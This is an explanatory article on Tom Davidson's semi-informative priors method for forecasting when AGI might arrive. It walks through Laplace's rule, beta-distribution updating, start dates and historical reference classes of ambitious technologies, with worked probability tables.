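# Forecasting technical milestones from the history of large engineering projects: the semi-informative priors method

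## The forecasting problem and the basic ideas

The semi-informative priors method estimates the probability that people will reach a hard technical goal within a given period, such as the next ten or twenty years. It is particularly suited to goals that a research field has pursued for decades without success, when nobody can say with confidence how much work remains. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, set out the method in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that matches any human at practically every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person to do the work. The software could be a single system or a collection of narrower systems working together.

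In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argues against treating some sixty years of failure to build AI as a good reason for pessimism. If people had tried and failed for thousands of years, the next few decades would add little to the total effort and would be unlikely to bring success. But people have tried to build AI for only a few decades, so the next few could contain a large share of all the effort ever made. It is also still unclear whether AI is the sort of goal that takes decades or millennia. Optimists and pessimists agree that past failure is evidence but disagree about how much weight it deserves. Quantifying that weight requires a few terms from probability theory.

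### Priors, updating and conditional probability

A prior is the probability one holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. Karnofsky's example is a founder who announces that her company will be the next Google. A listener who knows nothing else about the company can start from a very small probability, because there are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any become anything like Google. Facts about the product or the customers may raise that probability, but they would have to raise it a great deal to make the claim likely.

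Updating means revising a probability in light of evidence. In this method, the main evidence is that something has not happened. For example, an angler tries a lake she does not know. She thinks it is equally likely to be well stocked or nearly empty. Her chance of a catch in any hour would be 1 in 2 if it is well stocked and 1 in 10 if it is nearly empty, so her chance in the first hour is the average of the two, 30%. She catches nothing in that hour. Blank hours are more common on a nearly empty lake (9 in 10) than on a stocked one (1 in 2), so the probability that the lake is nearly empty rises to about 64%, and her chance of a catch in the next hour drops to about 24%. After three blank hours, it is about 16%.

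The estimate falls with each failure, but three bad hours do not bring it close to zero. How far it falls also depends on what the angler believed at the start. If she had been certain that the chance was 1 in 10, the failures would not have changed her estimate.

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given B. A man of 85 has a far better chance of reaching 90 than a newborn boy has, because the man's chance is conditional on having already survived 85 years. All of Davidson's forecasts are conditional probabilities. His "pr(AGI by 2036)" is shorthand for the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, writes the condition out in full in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), its illustrated guide to the report.

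The forecast depends heavily on how long one assumes AGI has not been developed. Replying to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson said that his estimate of 8% for 2036 falls to about 4% if one rules out AGI until the end of 2028. That assumption removes eight of the sixteen years in the forecast and adds eight years of failure. Davidson concedes that his prior is, strictly, also a posterior (a probability after updating on evidence), because it already takes into account the failures up to 2020. It is a prior with respect to the evidence he leaves out.

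### Reference classes and the two views

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the summary of his report, Davidson imagines someone who guesses that a new building will stand for about another month because it has stood for about a month so far. The guess is silly because we know that buildings typically stand for many years, and we learn very little by comparison from watching this one for a month.

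Choosing the reference class is difficult. A garden shed and a cathedral are both buildings, but they suggest different lifetimes. AGI likewise resembles several kinds of past development, from the declared goals of well-funded research fields to the rare inventions that changed how everybody works, and these suggest different odds. Davidson used four classes. His reviewers proposed many more, and he accepts that other authors would have reached somewhat different probabilities.

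Forecasting from a reference class is called taking the outside view, a term Davidson borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view if they list the jobs, estimate how long each will take and arrive at six weeks. They take the outside view if they ask the neighbours how long their kitchens took, and the answer might be four months. The couple's list is more detailed, but it leaves out problems nobody foresaw, such as a late delivery, while the neighbours' four months include any delays they had.

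For AGI, an inside view might start from the computation needed to train such a system and the date when somebody could afford it. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra built such a forecast. Other inside-view forecasts start from the problems that remain unsolved, or from how far today's systems are from AGI and how fast that gap is closing. Davidson's outside view uses much coarser facts. A well-funded field is explicitly trying to build AGI, and science and engineering have produced many impressive advances over the last few centuries. Both facts favour success, but developments as transformative as AGI are very rare. Davidson admits that he stretches Kahneman's term "outside view" a little, since he gives some weight to loose analogies as well as close ones.

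Davidson regards the outside and inside views as complementary. The outside view supplies a starting estimate, and inside-view evidence then moves it up or down. He starts with the outside view because an inside view requires difficult judgements about the steps to AGI, and the forecaster may have the steps wrong. A serious drawback is that the method ignores how good current AI systems are and how fast the field is progressing. Davidson grants that for some people this is the most important evidence available.

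### The isolation thought experiment

To illustrate this restriction, suppose that someone went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of AI as a field. Once a year she learns how much effort went into AI research, such as the number of researcher-years and the amount of computation, and whether anybody has built AGI. She hears nothing about chess programs, speech recognition or chatbots. By 2021, nobody has built AGI. What probability could she then reasonably assign to AGI being built by some later year?

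She can still reason from how long other ambitious projects took. Statisticians express complete ignorance with "uninformative" priors, which depend only on the count of successes and failures. Davidson remarks that such a prior would give the same forecast for AGI, for a ladder to the moon and for touching a goat. His own prior is "semi-informative" because it adds enough history to distinguish such goals.

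The weakness of this thought experiment is that real forecasters have not been isolated. Anyone who chooses a starting probability today already knows that AGI did not arrive in 1960 or in 1990. In the forum discussion, Davidson acknowledged that this knowledge may have influenced his preferred range, which would make the range too conservative. The failures would then have been counted twice, first in lowering the starting probability and again in the update.

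### The 2021 report and its target year

Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report on 25 March 2021. The foundation funds technical research and policy work on the risks of advanced AI, and it wanted some basis for anticipating when advanced AI might arrive. Cotra's work supplied a detailed inside view, and Davidson's was meant to approach the same problem differently. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed the full report, and Davidson linked to the reviews with his replies. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting the ideal mathematical paper, whose introduction makes all the assumptions clear, with the less ideal one, whose readers have to search for them. That search is worthwhile with this method because the assumptions largely determine the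 answer.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the probability of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. Davidson chose the same end date, 2036, so that readers could compare the two numbers. The comparison is inexact because Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to be less restrictive than AGI, since a system that greatly sped up science could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Unlike Davidson's, his estimate was an inside view, based in large part on long conversations with a few AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical obstacles. He called the 10% moderately robust and said he was highly confident only that the probability was at least 1%.

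Davidson's central estimate is a probability of about 8% that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and other inputs that he finds plausible give results from 1% to 18%. He presents these as reasonable degrees of belief and makes no claim to have measured an objective chance. Four inputs go into each calculation:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success one gives to the first unit of effort, before seeing any failure;
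- the number of virtual successes, which sets how fast failures lower the estimate;
- the start date, from which one begins to count failures (Davidson's own term is "regime start-time");
- the definition of a trial, meaning what counts as one unit of effort: a calendar year, say, or a given percentage rise in the total research done or in the computing power used.

An update rule is a specific choice of all four inputs. Davidson's summary includes only three because he left out the virtual successes to keep the explanation simple. The first-trial probability affects the result most and is the hardest to determine.

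Karnofsky later used the report to ask how much evidence a bolder forecast would need. He forecast AI able to automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology, giving it more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The report's central figures for AGI by the same years are 8%, 13% and 20%. He judged these to be "not much lower" than his own and concluded that the burden of proof on detailed arguments about AI is not enormous. That seems fair for 2036, but the gap for 2100 is wider than the phrase suggests. Moving from 20% to two-thirds raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, which requires evidence eight times as probable if the technology is coming this century as if it is not. Some of the gap may come from the difference in targets, since any AGI would meet Karnofsky's description, but something short of AGI might meet it too.

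### Three kinds of target

The method suits open research goals, where nobody has a design known to work and nobody can say what fraction of the work is complete, but not every technical goal. AGI was an open research goal in 1956 and still was when Davidson wrote. Davidson agreed with a forum reader that the framework could also cover mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. Like the angler, researchers working on such goals have reason, after each year without success, to think the goal is harder than they had supposed.

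Building from a known design is different. Engineers putting up a bridge of a familiar type know what to build and why it will stand, but they worry about money, permits and mistakes on site. They are closer to someone with ten keys, exactly one of which opens the door. Her first key has a 1 in 10 chance of working. If it fails, the second has a 1 in 9 chance, and after nine failures the tenth is certain to work. Each failure raises her chances because it rules out one of a known number of possibilities, while for the angler it lowers them. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the method where one knows what fraction of the progress has been made. Past cases can still show the bridge builders how late such projects usually finish, but a calculation in which every year without a bridge makes the bridge less likely would mislead them.

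Goals can move from one condition to the other, and the moment may be hard to spot. Davidson notes that physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 there was an atom bomb. At some point in those fifteen years, the bomb went from an open question to an engineering project, and a forecaster midway through would have struggled to say which it was.

The method can also be checked on tests that some system has already passed, by going back to an earlier date, using only what people knew then, and seeing what probability it would have given. Hindsight may bias this check by influencing the choice of starting probability, as it may have done for AGI. The choice of tests can also bias it, because any cautious method will look too slow against a list of only passed tests. A fair check also has to include goals that people set at the same time and still haven't reached.

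## How years without success change the forecast

The angler in the fishing example had two possible lakes to consider. For researchers working on an open problem, the chance of success in any one year could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to update over that whole range. Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, then changes it because it gives poor forecasts for ambitious research.

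### Laplace's rule and the sunrise problem

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the n days so far. The share of past days on which it rose is a poor estimate, because it gives 100% after only three days. The same method gives a 0% chance of reaching a goal that nobody has reached yet, no matter how briefly people have tried.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Updating on n sunrises then gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for a sunrise tomorrow, which is 4/5 after three days and 1001/1002 after a thousand. You get the same answer if you imagine two extra days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without, and take the share of all the days that had a sunrise. Davidson calls the imaginary days virtual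 observations and thinks the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was the first to use them.

For AGI, let each calendar year be a trial. Counting from 1956, researchers had failed 64 times by the end of 2020. The two virtual observations bring the total to 66, of which one is a success, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66, or about 1.5%. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 fail is

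65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That is about 80%, which leaves a 20% probability of AGI by 2036.

### Why Laplace's rule is too optimistic

In 1956, with no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year. The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, so the rule gives a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, still gives 82%. Sixty-four years without success lower these estimates a lot, but they start so high that Davidson still considers the result for 2036 too high.

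One commenter on Davidson's work doubted that Laplace's figures were so unreasonable, given how optimistic the field's founders were. In their proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, the founders predicted a significant advance on at least one major problem if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. Davidson accepted this as some reason to start with a higher probability than he otherwise would, though not as high as 50%. The proposal is weak support for Laplace's figures, since a significant advance on one problem is much less than AGI.

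The rule's early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials and the chance of AGI within it is 83%. If a trial lasts a month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance is 99%. The chance rises even though the research is the same, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is. One could miss this by looking only at the forecast for 2036, which is about 20% with either trial length because the long run of failures has by then outweighed the starting assumption.

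Davidson solves this by choosing the first-trial probability and the trial length together. For example, a forecaster might give the first twenty years of work a 10% chance of success. That requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 if a trial lasts a year and 1/2161 if it lasts a month. Either way, the chance of success in the first ten years is about 5.3%.

### The beta distribution and the update rule

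Laplace assumed that every value of p is equally likely. To start from a lower probability, Davidson instead uses a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher at the values of p the forecaster finds more plausible. Its shape depends on the number of virtual successes, v, and virtual failures, b. With one of each, the curve is flat, which matches Laplace's assumption. With one virtual success and 299 virtual failures, nearly all of the area under the curve lies close to 0, which suits a forecaster who expects the goal to be hard.

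In symbols, the height of the curve at p is proportional to

pᵛ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

The average value of p under this curve, called the expected value and written E(p), is v/(v + b). It is the probability of success that one should give to the next trial. Before any real trial, it equals the first-trial probability, 1/N, so v/(v + b) = 1/N, which means that v + b = vN.

Now suppose that n trials fail. If the true chance of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, says to multiply the old curve by this probability:

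pᵛ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ = pᵛ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹.

The result is another beta distribution, with b + n in place of b. Each real failure therefore has the same effect as one more virtual failure, and the chance for the next trial becomes

E(p) = v/(v + b + n) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

The main text of Davidson's report omits the division sign from the last expression, but his mathematical appendix has it right.

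With one virtual success, this simplifies to 1/(N + n). The probability that the next trial fails is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the probability that the one after it fails too is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. Multiplying m of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one success in the next m trials:

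m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, and 16/(1 + 64 + 16) gives the same 20% as before. For N = 300, Davidson's central value, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. For N = 100 it gives 16/179, or 8.9%. Both match the figures in his report. He chose N from the record of past projects and prefers values between 100 and 1,000. (Epoch AI's guide gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his forecast for 2036. The first-trial probability is 1/300, or about 0.3%.)

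Davidson acknowledges that his mathematics has precedents. With one virtual success, his method is equivalent to a prior called c\*, which Carnap discussed in *The Logical Foundations of Probability*. Carnap's "logical width", the fraction of possible cases in which a statement is true, corresponds closely to the first-trial probability. Other writers had also proposed beta distributions as a generalisation of Laplace's rule. Davidson knew of nobody who had treated the start date and the definition of a trial as open choices, though he says his search was brief.

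### Low starting probabilities and the median wait

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the probability of success within m trials reaches one half when m = N − 1. With one trial a year and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait is therefore 299 years, meaning success is as likely to come within that time as after it. Each year without success adds a year to the median remaining wait, which is N − 1 + n years after n failures. For a forecast that started at 1/300 in 1956, the median remaining wait at the end of 2020 is 363 years.

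Whether an extra 64 years matters depends on how long one expected to wait. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she had expected rain on half of all days, her estimate for the next day drops from 1/2 to 1/12. If she had expected rain on one day in fifty, it drops only from 1/50 to 1/60, because she would have predicted ten dry days anyway.

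The same thing happens with AGI. The following figures, calculated from the formula, compare a forecast made in 1956 for the next sixteen years with one made after 64 failures for the sixteen years to 2036.

| First-trial probability | Next 16 years, forecast in 1956 | Next 16 years, forecast after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
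| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

At 1/1000, the failures hardly change the forecast, so a person who puts AGI by 2036 at 1 or 2% cannot justify that figure by how long researchers have been trying. In this model, almost all of the pessimism has to come from a belief, held before the work began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

The failures limit the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 to at most 16/80, or 20%, because N − 1 cannot fall below 0. This cap assumes that trials are calendar years, the count starts in 1956 and there is one virtual success. Even someone who was nearly certain in 1956 that AGI would arrive the following year should have lowered their forecast for 2036 to about 20% by 2020.

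### The number of virtual successes

Two forecasters who agree on the first-trial probability can still respond differently to failure if one is more confident in that estimate. The number of virtual successes, v, measures this confidence. For a given N, a larger v concentrates the curve around 1/N, so the same failures move the estimate less. If v is very large, failures have almost no effect, as with the angler who was certain of her chance from the start.

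Davidson links this confidence to reference classes, a connection he credits to his reviewers Hájek and Strasser. AGI resembles several groups of past projects that differ in difficulty, which is a reason to choose a small v. If it clearly belonged to one group whose projects had all proved about equally hard, one could be confident of its difficulty and choose a large v.

Davidson chooses v by asking which updates seem reasonable. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and v = 0.1, fifty failures would cut the estimate to 1/600. He considers that drop far too large, since fifty failures are not surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. It would make sense only if one had known beforehand that AGI was either very easy or very hard. With v = 10, a hundred failures would lower the estimate only to 1/110. He considers that drop too small, because a run of a hundred failures has only a 37%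 chance if the yearly chance is 1/100. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, partly because it makes the median wait simple to calculate.

His results for AGI by 2036, counting calendar years from 1956, are as follows.

| First-trial probability | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
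| 1/1000 | 0.93% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of v matters little unless the first-trial probability is high. He thinks the drop from 8.9% to 6.4% overstates the difference, because forecasters often choose the first-trial probability by asking how likely success is within, say, the first hundred years. Halving v lowers that chance, so they would have to raise the first-trial probability to compensate. He suggests that someone who wants a 50% chance of success in the first century would use 1/100 with v = 1 and something near 1/50 with v = 0.5, which gives 8.0% for 2036. Keeping the chance at exactly 50% requires about 1/68 and gives 7.3%, so the adjustment closes somewhat less of the gap than his example suggests.

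The choice of v has a larger effect on forecasts for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving from v = 1 to v = 0.5 lowers the probability of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. With 1/300, the same change raises the probability that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%. Someone interested only in the next twenty years can largely ignore the choice, but it matters for any claim about whether AGI will ever arrive.

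### The start date

Counting failures requires a start date, which Davidson defines as the time before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. He mainly uses 1956, but other dates are defensible. One is around 1945, when engineers built the first digital computer. Another is around 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's, since one might think that earlier attempts never had a real chance.

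The count could also start much earlier, perhaps in 5000 BC, since people have tried to automate parts of their work since the first societies. Davidson gives these early years less weight because technology advanced far more slowly then, so a year in the Bronze Age offered less chance of producing AGI than a year in the computer age. If every year counted equally, the earlier start would add almost 7,000 failures and push the forecast for 2036 down to about 0.2%, whatever first-trial probability one chose.

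He tries three ways of weighting the years, each scaled so that an average year since 1956 counts as one trial. Weighting by world population gives 168 trials between 5000 BC and 1956, and weighting by world economic growth gives 220. Weighting by growth in French income per person, his stand-in for technological progress, gives 139. He chose France because its records go back far enough and it was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. In notes to an older copy of the report on Open Philanthropy's website, he adds that the French measure probably understates ancient progress, since better technology then often increased the population rather than income per person.

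| First-trial probability | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 5000 BC, all years equal | From 5000 BC, weighted by technological progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 0.22% | 5.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.22% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.20% | 1.3% |

With the weights, even a start in 5000 BC reduces the forecast only moderately. A late start raises it noticeably only if the first-trial probability is high, because otherwise the failures between 1956 and 2000 don't lower the forecast much. After considering these variations, Davidson widened his range for calendar-year trials from 1.5–9% to 1–10% and left his central estimate at about 4%.

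An earlier start date has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. A forecaster who begins with 1/100 in 5000 BC and counts 139 failures before 1956 holds the same beliefs in 1956 as one who starts then with 1/239. In general, n₀ earlier failures have the same effect as replacing N with N + n₀/v. (In another of the notes, Davidson multiplies the earlier failures by v, but his own update rule requires dividing, which gives the same result when v = 1, as in his example.) Disputes about the proper start date therefore matter less than they seem to. With one virtual success, moving it from 1956 to 1945 is the same as raising N by 11, a trivial change for anyone unsure whether N should be 100 or 1,000.

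### "It has lasted Y years, so expect Y more"

Laplace's rule underlies the popular rule of thumb that something that has lasted Y years will last about Y more. With N = 2, the median remaining wait after n failures is n + 1, almost the same as the time already elapsed. Davidson's investigation left him suspicious of this reasoning.

The rule of thumb leaves out what one knew at the start. Someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and sees 64 failures should expect a median wait of another 363 years, whereas the rule predicts 64. The guess that a month-old building will stand for another month is wrong for the same reason. The rule works better once something has lasted much longer than anyone expected, because n is then much larger than N and the starting estimate has little effect. After 10,000 years of failed research, the same person's median wait would be another 10,299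 years, close to the rule's prediction of 10,000.

The forecast also depends on the number of virtual successes, v. Davidson remarks that with v = 0.5 the rule would become "expect about another 2Y years", rather than another Y. That figure is the inverse of the chance of success in the next year, which is about 1/(2Y) after a long run of failures. The median remaining wait is longer, at about 3Y years, because the yearly chance keeps falling as the failures continue.

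*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) had already used Laplace's rule as one argument for a Pareto distribution over waiting times. Under such a distribution, the chance of success in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure is the same as the chance in the next 30 after 30. Davidson's forecasts behave like this after a very long run of failures, but he considers it unreasonable near the start, because success in the next year after one year of failure would be as likely as success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, his method puts the first chance at 0.3% and the second at 8.4%.

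Fallenstein and Mennen were forecasting when researchers would first have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI, not when AGI itself would arrive. They compared that point to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New Paper* reports the pair's conclusion that a Pareto distribution should lead people to emphasize short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. For example, a Pareto distribution matching Laplace's rule after 64 years of failure has a median of 64 more years and gives a 20% chance of success in the next 16. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than a 1% chance in that period. Davidson also cites an unpublished article on Laplace's rule by the philosopher Toby Ord, but only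 for an estimate of how fast the number of AI researchers was growing.

Another commenter had expected Davidson to discuss the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who reached the same rule of thumb by a different route. Gott assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so we are as likely to be in the first half of that lifetime as in the second. The time remaining is therefore as likely to be longer than the Y years it has already lasted as shorter. More generally, the probability that it ends within the next t years is t/(Y + t). If a search for AGI has lasted 64 years, the chance that it ends within 16 more is 16/80, or 20%. This is Davidson's formula without the N − 1, which represents prior knowledge of how hard the goal is. Gott's argument therefore suits cases where we have no such knowledge, but we do have some about AGI.

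The commenter then proposed a change that would move the AGI forecast earlier. The number of people asking when AGI will arrive keeps growing, so they are not spread evenly over the years. If the number grows exponentially, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the last doubling time before AGI arrives. Someone who considers herself a random member of that group should then give even odds to AGI arriving within the next doubling time. But if the doubling time were seven years, she would have reached the same conclusion in 1960, 1990 and 2020, so no number of years of failure would lengthen her forecast.

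## How past projects set the starting probability

Unlike Gott, Davidson uses the history of other projects to estimate the first-trial probability, 1/N. His estimates assume one virtual success and trials of one calendar year, counted from 1956. A year counts only if a research field keeps working on the goal.

### Converting a track record into a probability

Davidson proposes that the forecaster first list several reference classes, each highlighting a different feature of the goal that might affect how long it takes. She then estimates or bounds the first-trial probability for each class, using data where they exist and her own judgement where they don't. Finally, she weighs the results by how relevant each class is to the goal, either with a formula or informally.

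Historical records rarely give the chance of success in the first year of a project. They are more likely to support a statement such as "about a quarter of these projects succeed within a hundred years". With one virtual success, the chance of success within the first m years is m/(N − 1 + m). Setting this equal to a chance q and solving for N gives

N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q.

If q is 25% and m is 100, then (1 − q)/q is 3 and N is 301, so the first-trial probability is about 1/300. The same formula relates the other first-trial probabilities to chances over longer periods.

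| First-trial probability | Success within 30 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 38% | 51% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| 1/300 | 9% | 14% | 25% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 1/3000 | 1% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Davidson illustrates the procedure with invented data. If researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within twenty years, the starting probability is 1/61. If technologies with as much effect on automation as AGI arrive less than once a century, it is below 1/100. If ambitious research fields have more than a 5% chance of success in their first fifty years, it is above about 1/1000. A forecaster might give little weight to the first figure because she sees AGI as a large collection of hard problems rather than a single one. She would then settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which Davidson also reaches with real data.

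### Ambitious technologies pursued by a serious field

Davidson gives the most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. He counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a few decades. AGI met both conditions when he wrote.

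His evidence is in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report. He says that ideally he would have measured how often such fields succeed. Instead he lists impressive advances to show how far research can get in several decades. The supplement has ten entries, but the DNA entry has two end dates. Counting it twice gives the eleven examples the report mentions, and the durations below then match the supplement's mean of 78 years and the report's median of 75.

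| Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1895: physicists do not know of the electron or the nucleus | 1970: the Standard Model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1930: physicists do not know of the strong nuclear force | 1945: the atom bomb | 15 |
| 1789: Lavoisier defines a chemical element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927: biologists do not know that DNA carries genetic information | 1957: the relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins | 30 |
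| 1927: the same | 2020: rapid DNA sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
| 1900: treatments for infection come mostly from folklore | 1962: most of today's classes of antibiotic | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled heavier-than-air flight | 1969: the moon landing and the jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1945: the first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| 1881: the first solar panel | 2017: solar panels supply 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
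| 1880: electrification begins in the US and Britain | 1960: electrification is complete | 80 |
| 1712: the first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80% of US power | 148 |

Many of these dates are open to dispute. The atom bomb took fifteen years counting from 1930, but nobody was trying to build one then. It took three years counting from 1942, when the United States set up the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, point out that the project could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, so the count could also be about fifty years. A median wait of three years would give a first-trial probability of 1/4, fifteen years would give 1/16, and fifty years would give about 1/50. None of these periods closely resembles AI research after 1956, when people had set themselves the goal without understanding the principles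 behind it, whereas physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the Manhattan Project began.

The steam engine already worked in 1712, so its 148 years measure how long it took to spread. The entries for solar panels, electrification and the internet also measure adoption. Without these four entries, the median falls from 75 years to 69 and the mean from 78 to 61. Using the median, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises only from 10.3% to 10.7%.

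The choice of finish date matters more for flight. If the goal was a machine that could carry a person in powered flight, the effort finished in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew. The start date then has to be well before 1900, because inventors had been experimenting with gliders for much of the nineteenth century. A finish date of 1969 would instead measure how far aviation had come by then.

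A more serious problem is that few of the entries fit the definition of the class. Physicists in 1895 and biologists in 1927 were exploring new areas. Their fields went on to produce the Standard Model and gene editing, but nobody had set these as goals at the start. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* itself raises the possibility that goals set in advance succeed less often than flexible exploration. If so, the list is a better guide to whether AI research will produce something transformative than to whether it will produce AGI.

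Davidson derives three figures from this class. He argues that one should give AGI more than a 3% chance within a hundred years of sustained effort and more than 1% within thirty, which requires a first-trial probability above 1/3000. He adds that it should probably be above 1/1000. Taking the 78-year average at face value would give something between 1/100 and 1/50, and he uses 1/50 as an optimistic estimate, for people who think AGI resembles the quicker examples. (The median is the safer figure to use, because with one virtual success the model's mean wait is infinite.)

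His conservative estimate is 1/300. It allows for the failed projects missing from the list, and for AGI being harder than anything on it. It also allows for the chance that AGI will consist of thousands of specialised systems, which could take more than a century and several separate breakthroughs to complete.

### The missing failures

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* acknowledges that the examples were included because they succeeded. A forecaster in 1956 could not have known whether AGI would be one of these successes or one of the many research efforts that failed. Davidson therefore divides his conservative estimate by three.

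Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 fits the list of eleven examples if the list omits about nineteen comparable projects that went on for 75 years without success. At 1/300, a project has a 20% chance of success within 75 years. Six of the eleven examples took 75 years or less, and six successes at that rate would fit a total of thirty projects. If the list omits a hundred such projects, the same calculation gives about 1/1300, slightly below Davidson's preferred range. He gives no count of failures, so the division by three is a guess at their number.

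The durations suggest that the list is missing slow projects. If the median wait is 75 years, the model implies that a quarter of projects take more than 225 years, but the longest on the list took 148. Under the model, the chance that eleven independent projects would all finish within 148 years is about 1%. One explanation is that a list of completed projects from the last three centuries would include few slow ones. Another is that projects of this kind differ less in difficulty than the model assumes, which would be a reason to use more virtual successes.

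Davidson has two replies to the charge of selection bias, though he thinks they address it only "to a small extent". First, only years of sustained effort count as trials, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless goals, so a field that has kept going for many years is more likely than most to be pursuing something achievable. Second, experts regard AGI as feasible, and many failed projects lacked that support. But if a field can lose its researchers and funding, a forecast for a particular year must also allow for the possibility that the trials stop.

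Nor does persistence guarantee success, as fusion power shows. Fusion is one of ten technologies in another dataset, whose documentation is titled *Overview*. The compilers chose important and ambitious technologies whether or not anybody had finished them:

- artificial intelligence, up to its first "winter", when funding and interest collapsed;
- atomically precise manufacturing;
- clean meat, grown from cells;
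- DNA nanotechnology;
- fusion reactors;
- genetic circuits;
- quantum computing;
- RNA vaccines;
- engineered negligible senescence, which aims to repair the damage of ageing;
- solid-state batteries.

A list like this is much closer to what Davidson needed. It includes both RNA vaccines, which hundreds of millions of people have received, and fusion reactors, which do not yet supply electricity. However, the compilers wanted to explain how research fields become established, so they recorded when each field began and when it became self-sustaining, or no longer likely to disappear suddenly, but not when the technology first worked. They consider quantum computing self-sustaining from 1996, when the US government announced its interest.

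The dataset therefore cannot supply a first-trial probability by itself. It could help with the start dates, the weakest part of Davidson's list, although according to *Overview*, choosing these years took more subjective judgement than the rest of the work. Somebody would still have to define success for each technology and count the unfinished ones as failures to date. The sample also leans towards academic research. The compilers left their data on reusable spaceflight out of the analysis because most of that work took place outside universities.

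### Manhattan, Apollo and the electrical grid

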